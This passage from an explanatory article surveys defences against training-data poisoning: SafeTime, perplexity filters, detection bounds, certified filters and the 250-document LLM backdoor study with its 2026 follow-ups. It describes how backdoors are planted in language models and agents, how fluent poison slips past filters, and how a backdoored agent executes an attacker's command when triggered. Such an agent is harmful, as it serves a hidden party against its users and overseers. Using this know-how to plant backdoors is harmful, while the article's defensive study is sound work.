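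TimeGuard did less well on readings from electricity transformers. Against the stronger of two attacks, it scored 0.652, compared with 0.648 for PDB, and it raised the error on clean inputs by 14%. The score also has a weakness, because any forecast far from the attacker's target scores well, even if it is also far from the truth.

### SafeTime: looking for planted answers

To teach a model a false forecast, an attacker has to put false answers in the training data. *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (Obioma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeTime, a defence based on this requirement. SafeTime examines the recorded values before anyone trains a forecaster on them.

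Let $X$ be the recent history, $Y_0$ the natural continuation, and $T$ equal to 1 when the history ends with the trigger and 0 otherwise. If $\Delta$ is the attacker's change, the recorded continuation is

$$Y=Y_0+T\Delta$$

Under squared error, the best possible forecast $f^*$ is the average of $Y$ for that history. For a history with the trigger, this gives

$$f^*(X,1)=\bar{Y}_0+\bar{\Delta}$$

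where the bars mark averages over all cases with that history. The first average is what would naturally have followed, and the second is the attacker's change, so the backdoor moves the forecast by exactly $\bar{\Delta}$. If that average is zero, there is no backdoor.

In the town example, the attacker could lower half of the 88 hours by 20 megawatts and the other half by 40, and the model would learn to forecast 30 too low. But if the attacker raised half of them by 30 and lowered the rest by 30 at random, the average change would be zero and the forecast wouldn't change. Varying the individual changes can't hide the backdoor completely, because their average must still differ from zero. Each extra planted event makes that average change easier for the model to learn and for a defender to find.

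The equation is exact only for squared error. Most models in the study used a related loss that is less sensitive to large errors, and with that loss the shift in the forecast may not equal the average change. Obioma and colleagues also tested models trained on squared and absolute errors and report that the defence still worked.

#### How the test uses other days

The defender doesn't know the natural continuation or where the triggers are, so SafeTime looks for shapes that recur more than they should. Recurrence alone is not suspicious. Traffic rises every weekday morning, and in the electricity data one day's readings often looked almost exactly like the next day's. SafeTime therefore compares unusual moments with the same time of day on other days:

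1. It finds moments when a channel, or a group of channels, changes by an unusual amount for that time of day.
2. It measures how closely the readings around those moments resemble one another.
3. It moves each moment by a random whole number of days, measures the resemblance again, and repeats this 200 times.
4. It flags channels in which the original resemblance is far above the shifted ones, judged against the variation across other channels.

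The quantity behind the test is

$$\Gamma_c=A_c(\mathcal{B})-\mathbb{E}\left[A_c(\mathcal{B}\text{ shifted by whole days})\right]$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of unusual moments and $A_c$ is the average resemblance in channel $c$. The morning rush resembles itself at the original moments, but it does so on the shifted days too, so the difference is small. A planted shape appears mainly at the planted moments. If some shifted moments happen to land on other planted events, the difference shrinks and the test becomes more cautious.

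When SafeTime tests a channel as part of a group, it builds the comparison shape from the other members, so that the channel isn't compared with its own data. It also tests channels individually, in case an attacker altered only one. The threshold rises with the number of tests. With 358 channels, the threshold for a channel tested alone is about 4.7 standard deviations, although the researchers don't claim that this guarantees a particular false-alarm rate.

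#### Confirming and replacing the values

SafeTime then predicts each flagged channel from unflagged ones and checks whether the recurring shape remains in the residuals. If a storm raised demand at every substation, the rise could be predicted from the other substations, so little of it would remain. False readings at only a few substations would leave a residual because the other substations would not show the same change. This check removes some flags, and a similar check adds channels that the earlier tests missed.

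For every channel that is still flagged, SafeTime replaces all the values that the model would learn to predict, using a regression on the unflagged channels at the same moment:

$$\hat{x}_{c,t}=\beta_{c,0}+\sum_{j\,\text{unflagged}}\beta_{c,j}\,x_{j,t}$$

It leaves the input histories unchanged. A history that contains a trigger now comes before an estimate of ordinary behaviour, so the model learns to ignore the trigger even though nobody has identified it.

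#### Results

Obioma and colleagues tested SafeTime on three road traffic datasets, one weather dataset and one electricity dataset, with six kinds of forecasting model and four published attacks. In the main experiments, SafeTime found 2,759 of 2,765 attacked channels, or 99.8%.

They counted an attack as successful when the forecast was closer to the attacker's target than to the true continuation. This can happen by chance, so they also calculated an implanted effect, the success rate with the trigger minus the rate without it. The table shows the averages for BackTime, an attack that Nguyen and colleagues had also used.

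| Training | Attack success | Implanted effect | Change in error on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data, no defence | 79.5% | 0.644 | – |
| Poisoned data, TimeGuard | 31.1% | 0.181 | +3.9% |
| Poisoned data, SafeTime | 13.8% | 0.013 | −8.0% |
| Poisoned data, SafeTime's repair with the attacked channels known | 13.2% | 0.011 | −9.8% |
| Clean data | 23.0% | 0.115 | −10.7% |

SafeTime did almost as well as a defender who knew exactly which channels to repair. The last row gives a baseline, because even models trained on clean data reacted somewhat to the trigger. SafeTime reduced the implanted effect of a second attack from 0.185 to 0.030, but models trained on clean data scored 0.207, so this is weak evidence that it removed a backdoor. On the default model, SafeTime reduced the effects of the other two attacks from at least 0.577 to 0.051 or less. The largest remaining effect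 with any model was 0.124.

SafeTime wrongly flagged 124 channels in the poisoned series, so about 96% of its flags there were correct. In the clean versions of the five datasets, it flagged 16 of 1,177 channels, and eight of those were among the 21 weather channels. Replacing the values in those eight channels raised the average forecast error on the weather data by 4.4%, and raised one model's error by 37%. In one test on a poisoned weather series, SafeTime wrongly flagged nine channels, and the error on clean inputs rose threefold.

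The researchers also let an attacker study the complete algorithm and test poisoned data against it. In the main versions of this test, SafeTime found 351 of 352 attacked channels and reduced the implanted effects from between 0.606 and 0.946 to at most 0.015. Poisoning without coordinated timing across channels was harder to find but had little effect. The attacker's one clear success was a backdoor in a single electricity channel, where SafeTime reduced the effect only from 0.542 to 0.495 in one version and from 0.565 to 0.559 in another. SafeTime alone is therefore not enough for a utility worried about one particular substation.

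#### What SafeTime assumes

SafeTime can find a planted shape only if the shape recurs within a channel or appears in several channels at once. It tests for backdoors, so it would probably miss a 3% increase applied to every reading.

The repair also requires that the channels predict one another well and that fewer than half of them are attacked. In the traffic and electricity data, the other channels typically explained more than 90% of a channel's variation. Four of the 21 weather channels were much less predictable, which helps explain the damage from false flags in that data. A utility with readings from many substations might be able to use the repair, but one with only a total for the whole town would have no other channels to rebuild it from.

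Legitimate events can also recur irregularly. If a factory runs a large furnace on scattered afternoons, its substation's load will rise the same way each time, and data from the same hour on other days or from other substations won't account for the rise. SafeTime could flag the substation and replace its values with ones that omit the furnace's load. The utility should therefore find out what happens at a flagged substation before it trains on the replacement values.

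### Perplexity filters for language models

For a language model, the usual measure of prediction error is perplexity. The model reads a text one word or part of a word at a time and gives a probability to each one before seeing it. For a text of $N$ such pieces $w_1,\dots,w_N$, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

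Developers already use perplexity to clean web text. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a process that identifies each document's language, removes duplicates and computes the perplexity of the rest with a small model that predicts each word from only the previous four. It discards documents whose perplexity is above the limit for their language.

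The same approach can detect poisoned text. *BhashaGuard* (2026), a study of poisoned Hindi text, sets the limit at the 95th percentile of clean sentences and applies it separately with three reference models, so each filter flags about 5% of clean text. In a million clean documents, that is about 50,000 false alarms, while 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

A perplexity filter is best at removing text that nobody would naturally write, such as scrambled words or random characters. *Winter Soldier* (2025) tested defences against undisguised poisoned text. A separate quality classifier rated all of it as low quality. The paper says that a perplexity filter could remove it too, although its average perplexity was only 8.6, which isn't high in itself and has to be compared with that of clean text scored by the same model.

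#### Fluent falsehoods

Perplexity measures how predictable the words are, not whether a statement is true. "The meeting is on Tuesday" and "the meeting is on Thursday" are about equally predictable to a model that has no information about the meeting. A false answer in clear, conventional prose can have lower perplexity than a true one in awkward prose.

*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) tests defences against poisoned training examples that insert biased content, such as advertisements, into otherwise normal answers. Perplexity filters, bias detectors and language models used as judges all failed to catch the attack. With 25 poisoned examples, or 0.25% of the training data, one model gave biased answers 69% of the time on the targeted task. A second model trained on the first one's answers did so 77% of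 the time.

Wu and colleagues used three tasks to study benchmarks, and in all three the poisoned inputs had a lower median perplexity than the clean ones. They compared equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples and allowed the filter to flag at most 5% of the clean ones.

| Task | Median perplexity, clean inputs | Median perplexity, poisoned inputs | Poisoned examples caught |
|---|---|---|---|
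| Multiple-choice questions | 24.7 | 20.7 | 2.8% |
| Sentiment of social media posts | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0% |
| Open-ended questions | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0% |

Flagging 5% of the examples at random would have caught more. In the last two tasks, the trigger was a topic, and the inputs were ordinary, unaltered texts about it. Only the answers were false, so the inputs contained no tampering for a filter to detect.

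The problem persists with longer texts. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on 100 clean and 100 poisoned examples of a model's written reasoning. A threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned texts also removed 18% of the clean ones. *PoisonedParrot* (2025), which studied poisoning that makes a model reproduce copyrighted text, found that a perplexity filter strict enough to remove most of the poisoned data would also remove most of the clean data.

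These tests used prepared datasets, but text planted on the web reaches a model only if it gets through crawling and several stages of cleaning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) follows planted content through those stages. It reports that poison in natural formats is harder to catch than poison in the formats used in earlier work, and that it still affected the models trained on it.

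#### Honest text that a filter discards

Clean text is most likely to fail a perplexity filter when it is unlike the reference model's training data. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* warns that such filters remove text in minority dialects and in languages with little written material online. A model trained on few examples of a dialect gives the dialect's normal grammar a low probability, just as the town's model predicts rare cold evenings badly.

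Text that mixes languages causes similar problems. *BhashaKritika* (2025) ran a perplexity filter on machine-generated text in Indian languages, and the filter rejected more than 10% of the Tamil and Bengali text. English names and nouns affected the scores, although they are normal in such text.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested 16 automatic filters on web documents in African American Language and in mainstream English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the documents in African American Language. Only some of the filters use perplexity, so this is evidence about text filters in general. The loss matters more because this text is already scarce, making up 0.007% of the documents in one large collection.

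A defender can reduce the damage by setting a separate threshold for each language, dialect and kind of text, as the utility does for each hour and season. But each threshold needs enough trusted examples, which are scarce for the varieties that most need protection.

#### Low loss in language models

If fluent poison has unusually low perplexity, the defender could look for examples with the lowest perplexity instead of the highest. Wu and colleagues measured how well a model's loss on the answers separated poisoned examples from clean ones after the model had trained on the poisoned data for two epochs. Their measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a random poisoned example has a higher loss than a random clean one. It was 0.029 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.000 for the other two tasks, so the poisoned examples almost always had the lower loss.

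A filter that flags high-loss examples would therefore have failed almost completely, while one that flags low-loss examples could have separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones almost perfectly. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in images. Wu and colleagues suggest that reversing the filter may help, but they did not remove the low-loss examples and retrain. Their comparison covers only two small models and one training run for each task, and the forecasting results show that the difference in loss can disappear in other settings.

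Plenty of legitimate text has a low loss too, including licence notices, famous quotations and stock phrases. Comparing the loss before and after training on the suspect data could exclude some of it. A licence notice was probably easy to predict before training, so its loss can't fall much. A planted answer that contradicts what the model had learned should start with a high loss that falls quickly. The loss on unusual but genuine facts that appear many times could fall in the same way, so someone would still have to read the flagged examples.

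## What detection can and cannot guarantee

Every test for poisoned data can raise false alarms and can miss poison. How low the two rates can go together depends on how much the poisoned data overlap with the clean data. Let $P$ be the distribution of some measurement, such as the residual, on clean records, and let $Q$ be its distribution on poisoned ones. The total variation distance between them is

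$$\text{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A\,[\,Q(A)-P(A)\,]$$

where $A$ is any set of values and $P(A)$ is the probability that a clean record falls in it. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

If a test flags every record that falls in $A$, its false-alarm rate is $P(A)$ and its miss rate is $1-Q(A)$. Adding the two gives

$$P(A)+1-Q(A)=1-[\,Q(A)-P(A)\,]\ \ge\ 1-\text{TV}(P,Q)$$

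This floor holds for every threshold and for every other way of using the same measurement.

### One reading or a hundred

Suppose someone adds 1 megawatt to the town's readings, half the usual error of 2 megawatts. For two bell curves of equal width with centres $\delta$ standard deviations apart, the distance is $2\Phi(\delta/2)-1$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point $x$ standard deviations above its mean. Here $\delta=0.5$, so the distance is 0.20 and the two error rates on a single reading add up to at least 0.80. The best test flags every reading more than 0.5 megawatts above the prediction. It wrongly flags 40% of clean readings and misses 40% of altered ones. The usual 6-megawatt threshold raises far fewer false alarms but misses 99.4% of altered readings.

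A more accurate reference model would help a little. If its usual error were 1 megawatt, the same tampering would be a shift of one standard deviation, and the floor would drop to 0.62. Judging many altered readings together helps much more. The average of 100 independent errors from the original model has a standard deviation of 0.2 megawatts, so a shift of 1 megawatt is five standard deviations.

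| Readings judged together | Shift, in standard deviations of their average | Lowest possible sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.43 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.01 |

The table assumes that someone altered every reading in the group and that the errors are independent, which errors in neighbouring hours are not.

The table also compares tampering only with the case in which the town's demand has not changed. If demand had really grown by 1 megawatt, the residuals would have the same distribution as under tampering, so no number of residuals could distinguish the two explanations.

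### Altered sets and altered records

A defender can be almost certain that a dataset has shifted and still not know which records are responsible. Suppose someone raises 1,000 of the town's 10,000 readings, chosen at random, by 1 megawatt. The average residual rises by 0.1 megawatts, which is five times its standard deviation of 0.02, so the shift is clear. But flagging every reading with a residual above 0.5 megawatts would catch about 600 of the altered readings along with 3,600 clean ones, so only 14% of the flagged readings would be altered. Raising the limit to 6 megawatts would flag about 18 readings, six of them altered.

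The utility can still act on the first finding by quarantining the whole batch and replacing it with readings from another source, without identifying the 1,000 altered ones.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found a similar contrast in language models. They poisoned training data so that models came to favour a chosen subject, such as a country, even though the text never mentioned it. None of 11 defences that act on the training data consistently stopped this, even when the filter had a full description of the method and the target. One classifier, trained on labelled examples to sort records into clean data and four kinds of poison, was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Audits of the finished models sometimes revealed tampering, but worked less well when the behaviour depended on a trigger.

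In most of these experiments every training record was poisoned, so a filter had to recognise nearly all of them to help. That is harder than finding a few bad records in a good collection. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on record-by-record checks alone.

### A certificate for filters

A defender who can't find every poisoned record may be able to limit the harm done by those that remain. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) derives such a limit for classifiers when the defender removes outliers and then trains in the ordinary way. TRIM's bound instead limits damage from a trimmed fit.

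Suppose there are $n$ clean records, and the attacker adds $\epsilon n$ poisoned ones. The filter accepts only records in some region $F$, so any poison that survives must lie there. If $\hat\theta$ is the model that the defender ends up with, then

$$\frac{1}{n}L(\hat\theta;\text{clean})\ \le\ \min_\theta\left[\frac{1}{n}L(\theta;\text{clean})+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)\right]$$

where $L$ is the total loss on the clean records and $\ell$ is the loss on a single record. Training finds the model with the lowest total loss on all the surviving records, so its total can't exceed that of any other model $\theta$. For that other model, each poisoned record adds at most the worst loss possible anywhere in $F$. Losses are never negative, so the loss on the clean records alone can't exceed the total.

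In the town example, the clean readings from the 50 comparable evenings average 100 megawatts, with a mean squared error of 4, and the filter accepts readings between 94 and 106. An attacker adds five readings, so $\epsilon$ is 0.1. A prediction of 100 has a loss of at most 36 on any reading the filter accepts, so the bound is 4 + 0.1 × 36, or 7.6. The attacker does the most damage by setting all five readings to 106, which moves the prediction to 100.5 and raises the loss on clean readings to 4.3. The bound is loose here because it also counts the loss on the poisoned readings, which the model fits badly. Without a filter there would be no bound, because a single extreme reading could move the average by any amount.

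Steinhardt and colleagues need two assumptions to turn this into a guarantee about future cases. The dataset must be large enough for the loss on training records to be close to the loss on new ones, and the filter must not remove clean records that matter to the model. In the town, a strict filter could break the second assumption by removing the coldest evenings. The guarantee also requires a convex loss, which has no false minima where training could get stuck, so it does not apply to neural networks. It covers only average loss, so a backdoor or an attack on a few chosen cases could succeed while the average stays well within the guaranteed limit.

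They tested linear classifiers on four datasets, first with an ideal filter that knew each class's true centre and removed records too far from it. For the two image datasets, they then fitted the filter to the poisoned data, as a real defender would have to. The table omits the fourth dataset, which contains spam and ordinary email and was easier to attack than the image datasets.

| Task | Filter | Poison added | Error before | Error after |
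|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling handwritten 1s from 7s | Ideal | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| Telling dogs from fish | Ideal | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| Telling good film reviews from bad | Ideal | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| Telling handwritten 1s from 7s | Fitted to poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Telling dogs from fish | Fitted to poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 22% |

The 4% figures are the worst results of the attacks they tried. The certified limits were 7% for the digits and 10% for the dogs and fish. The film reviews were much easier to attack because they contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive or negative. A poisoned review can differ from clean ones in many of those words and still pass the filter.

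Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image tasks with up to 5% poison when they fitted the filter to the poisoned data. With 30%, the poison moved the estimated centres and the filter accepted records it should have removed. The calculation also requires the clean data, so it is useful for comparing filters during design but can't certify a model whose historical data is already suspect.

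### Filters against determined attackers

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% by adding 3% poisoned data. The attack worked despite five kinds of outlier filter, including one that removed records with a high training loss.

Newer filters have also done badly on text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tested several anomaly detectors and a language model acting as a judge. The anomaly detectors were set to flag 2% of the examples, which was the true share of poison, a figure a real defender wouldn't know. Most configurations found no poisoned examples. The best had an F1 score of 0.378 and missed more than half of the poisoned examples.

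Good published results can depend on how researchers made the poison they tested. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) examined filters for documents that a language model looks up while answering a question, so its findings apply to training data only by analogy. Removing one superficial cue from the test poison raised one filter's miss rate from 0% to 83%. Of 21 published evaluations, 12 did not report a false-alarm rate at the threshold they used.

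After the same change, the study's own detector missed 99% of the poisoned documents, even though it still scored a random poisoned document above a random clean one about 95% of the time. The scores had shifted, so the old threshold no longer separated the two groups. With a new threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, the detector missed 32% of them. Defenders therefore need to know a filter's error rates at the threshold they use, and recheck them when the data change.

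### Backdoors that look like natural features

A backdoor trigger is a pattern that a model has learned to associate with an answer, and clean data also contain many such patterns. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can tell triggers from these ordinary patterns by examining the data unless they assume something about what clean data look like or how the attack works.

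They support this with experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one, they made hats the trigger by adding them to some pictures of cats. The labels were still correct and the pictures were fairly plausible, but the trained classifier became more likely to label a picture "cat" if it contained a hat. In another, they left the training data unchanged, and adding a small picture of a tennis ball to an unrelated scene could still make the classifier label the scene "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) similarly reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

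The argument follows from the total variation bound. Suppose one photographer happened to take many pictures of cats in hats, and an attacker produced exactly the same pictures on purpose. The two datasets are identical, so the distance between them is zero and the two error rates of any test add up to at least 1, which is no better than guessing. A factory furnace that runs on scattered afternoons creates the same problem for the town, because an attacker could add the same rise to the same readings.

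Detection may still be possible, because this argument applies only to the data, and the utility can get other evidence by calling the factory. A defender may also not need to know whether a pattern is malicious. If a classifier labels every image containing a hat as a cat, that fault is worth fixing whoever caused it. However, removing every strong pattern would also remove much of what the model needs to learn.

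#### What successful methods assume

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they take for granted, and each assumption suggests a way for the defence to fail:

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean records separate clearly in the model's internal representation | The attacker designs the poison to blend in there |
| The trigger is small or has a simple shape | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
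| Poisoned records don't help the model with clean ones | The poisoned records have correct labels |
| Every pattern the model needs appears in more records than the attacker can poison | Some useful patterns are rare |

The last assumption would be a poor one for the town, where very cold evenings are both rare and important.

Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define the strength of a feature $\phi$ as

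$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

where $g_\phi(k)$ is how well the model does, on average, on examples with the feature when its training set contains $k$ others like them. A strong feature is one where a single extra example makes a large difference. The assumption has a good justification, because a natural feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better trigger.

Tests of the method used eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, with 1.5% to 10% of the images poisoned. Before any defence, accuracy on images with the trigger ranged from 11% to 76%. Removing the most suspicious tenth of the images, or a fifth in one case, and retraining raised this to between 83% and 85% in all eight cases, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 points. A rival method, which assumes that training on poisoned images doesn't help a model classify clean ones, did slightly better on triggered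 images in six of the cases but reached only 71% in one of the others.

The assumption failed at first in one case with 5% poison. The models had already learned the trigger so well that adding poisoned examples made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on smaller samples of the data solved this. The method also required training 100,000 models for each test, which would be infeasible for a large language model.

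SafeTime succeeded in forecasting because it assumes that a planted shape recurs at irregular times or in several channels, and it did worst on a backdoor in a single channel. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for collections of captioned images, assumes that poisoned examples must act together to influence a model and therefore share detectable patterns. It suppressed a range of attacks in 19 test configurations without needing to know what fraction of the data was poisoned, but it also removed examples from entirely clean collections. According to the paper, a shared pattern isn't necessarily malicious.

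Inspecting the finished model instead of the data has limits too. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that someone who controls the training process can produce a backdoored model that looks exactly like a clean one. That attacker has more power than one who can only alter records, so the result matters most to organisations that buy a model or pay someone else to train it.

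### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) is a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier work had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. Under that assumption, the largest models had seemed safer, because even 0.1% of their training text would be an implausible amount to plant.

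The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor didn't work with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

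The poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The share probably mattered so little partly because larger models need fewer examples to learn something. The clean text also presumably contained nothing about the trigger, so adding more of it would not have trained the response away.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the later training of an existing model. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

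Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the study didn't test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

#### What so small a share does to a filter

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean ones were about as long, the largest model's 260 billion training tokens came from about 155 million documents, and roughly one in 620,000 was poisoned. The next table uses the earlier rare-poison calculation for a filter that catches 90% of the 250 poisoned documents, or 225.

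| False-alarm rate | Clean documents flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,550,000 | 0.015% |
| 0.1% | 155,000 | 0.15% |
| 0.01% | 15,500 | 1.4% |
| 0.001% | 1,550 | 13% |
| 0.0001% | 155 | 59% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an analyst would read about 6,900 flagged documents for each poisoned one. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag only about one clean document in 690,000. Measuring a rate that low would take millions of documents known to be clean.

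A developer who only wants to protect the model can tolerate low precision. Discarding 1.55 million documents would remove 1% of the collection and leave 25 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed in the study. But an attacker who expects such a filter can plant ten times as many documents, and 250 will then get through, so the filter makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

### Follow-ups from 2026

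Later work suggests that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs is not always 250. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues mainly tested software agents with 0.1% poison, but they also tried much smaller amounts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the training text, the largest agent carried out the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of the prompts that contained the trigger. It never did so without the trigger. The exact rate is unreliable, because it comes from a single training run and a run with more poison gave a slightly lower rate. Still, ten times as many poisoned documents as in the earlier study had a much weaker effect on a harder behaviour, and the effect survived several stages of clean training. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch almost all of the poison.

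In *Phantom Transfer*, by contrast, the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. Clarke and colleagues found a third pattern, in which the attack needed clean examples to work. A model trained on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never showed the planted behaviour. After they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model showed it in 72% of responses to prompts with the trigger. When they kept the total at 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest with 30% poison and disappeared when all the examples were poisoned.

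Counting the poisoned examples in a batch isn't enough to tell whether it is harmless. A minimum number was necessary for the model to learn the triggered behaviour, but that number alone doesn't determine the result. One proposed explanation is that the model also needs clean examples without the trigger for contrast. If every example contains the trigger, the data doesn't show that the behaviour depends on the trigger rather than on the task as a whole.

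Planted text also has to get into the training data first. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates that a comment aimed at a random web page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the final dataset. Most pages have no comment section, and the developers' cleaning removes most of the comments that a crawler collects. But the cleaning is not designed to detect poison, and its filters passed about 5.5% of the planted comments that survived text extraction, compared with 7.2% of ordinary ones.

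That study also trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. Later training on clean examples reduced the bias, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. By contrast, the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted were stronger in larger models. The two studies planted different behaviours and used different later training, so neither establishes what would happen in the largest commercial models.

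Ordinary performance follows yet another rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, replaced larger shares of the training text with poison and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The results roughly fitted

$$\Delta\approx C\varepsilon^a$$

where $\Delta$ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share. The values of $C$ and $a$ changed with the model's size and the length of training. Simple theory predicts an exponent of 2, so that halving the poison would quarter the harm, but the measured exponents weren't whole numbers. Halder and colleagues suggest that this comes from the importance of rare examples, which training can't easily use without also giving poison more influence.

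For any positive exponent, the harm to ordinary performance shrinks towards zero as the poisoned share of the text does. If the exponent were 1, poison making up 0.00016% of the text would do about 1/6,000 as much harm as poison making up 1%. Extrapolating that far is risky, but the result fits the finding that backdoored models do as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. A developer who monitors perplexity on clean text could notice broad corruption of the training data but would almost certainly miss 250 poisoned documents.

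Anthropic nevertheless describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored". The attacker must choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can inspect the data and the trained model afterwards. A detection method invented next year can still find documents planted this year if the developer has kept an exact copy of the training data. But by then, people may already have been using the poisoned model for months.
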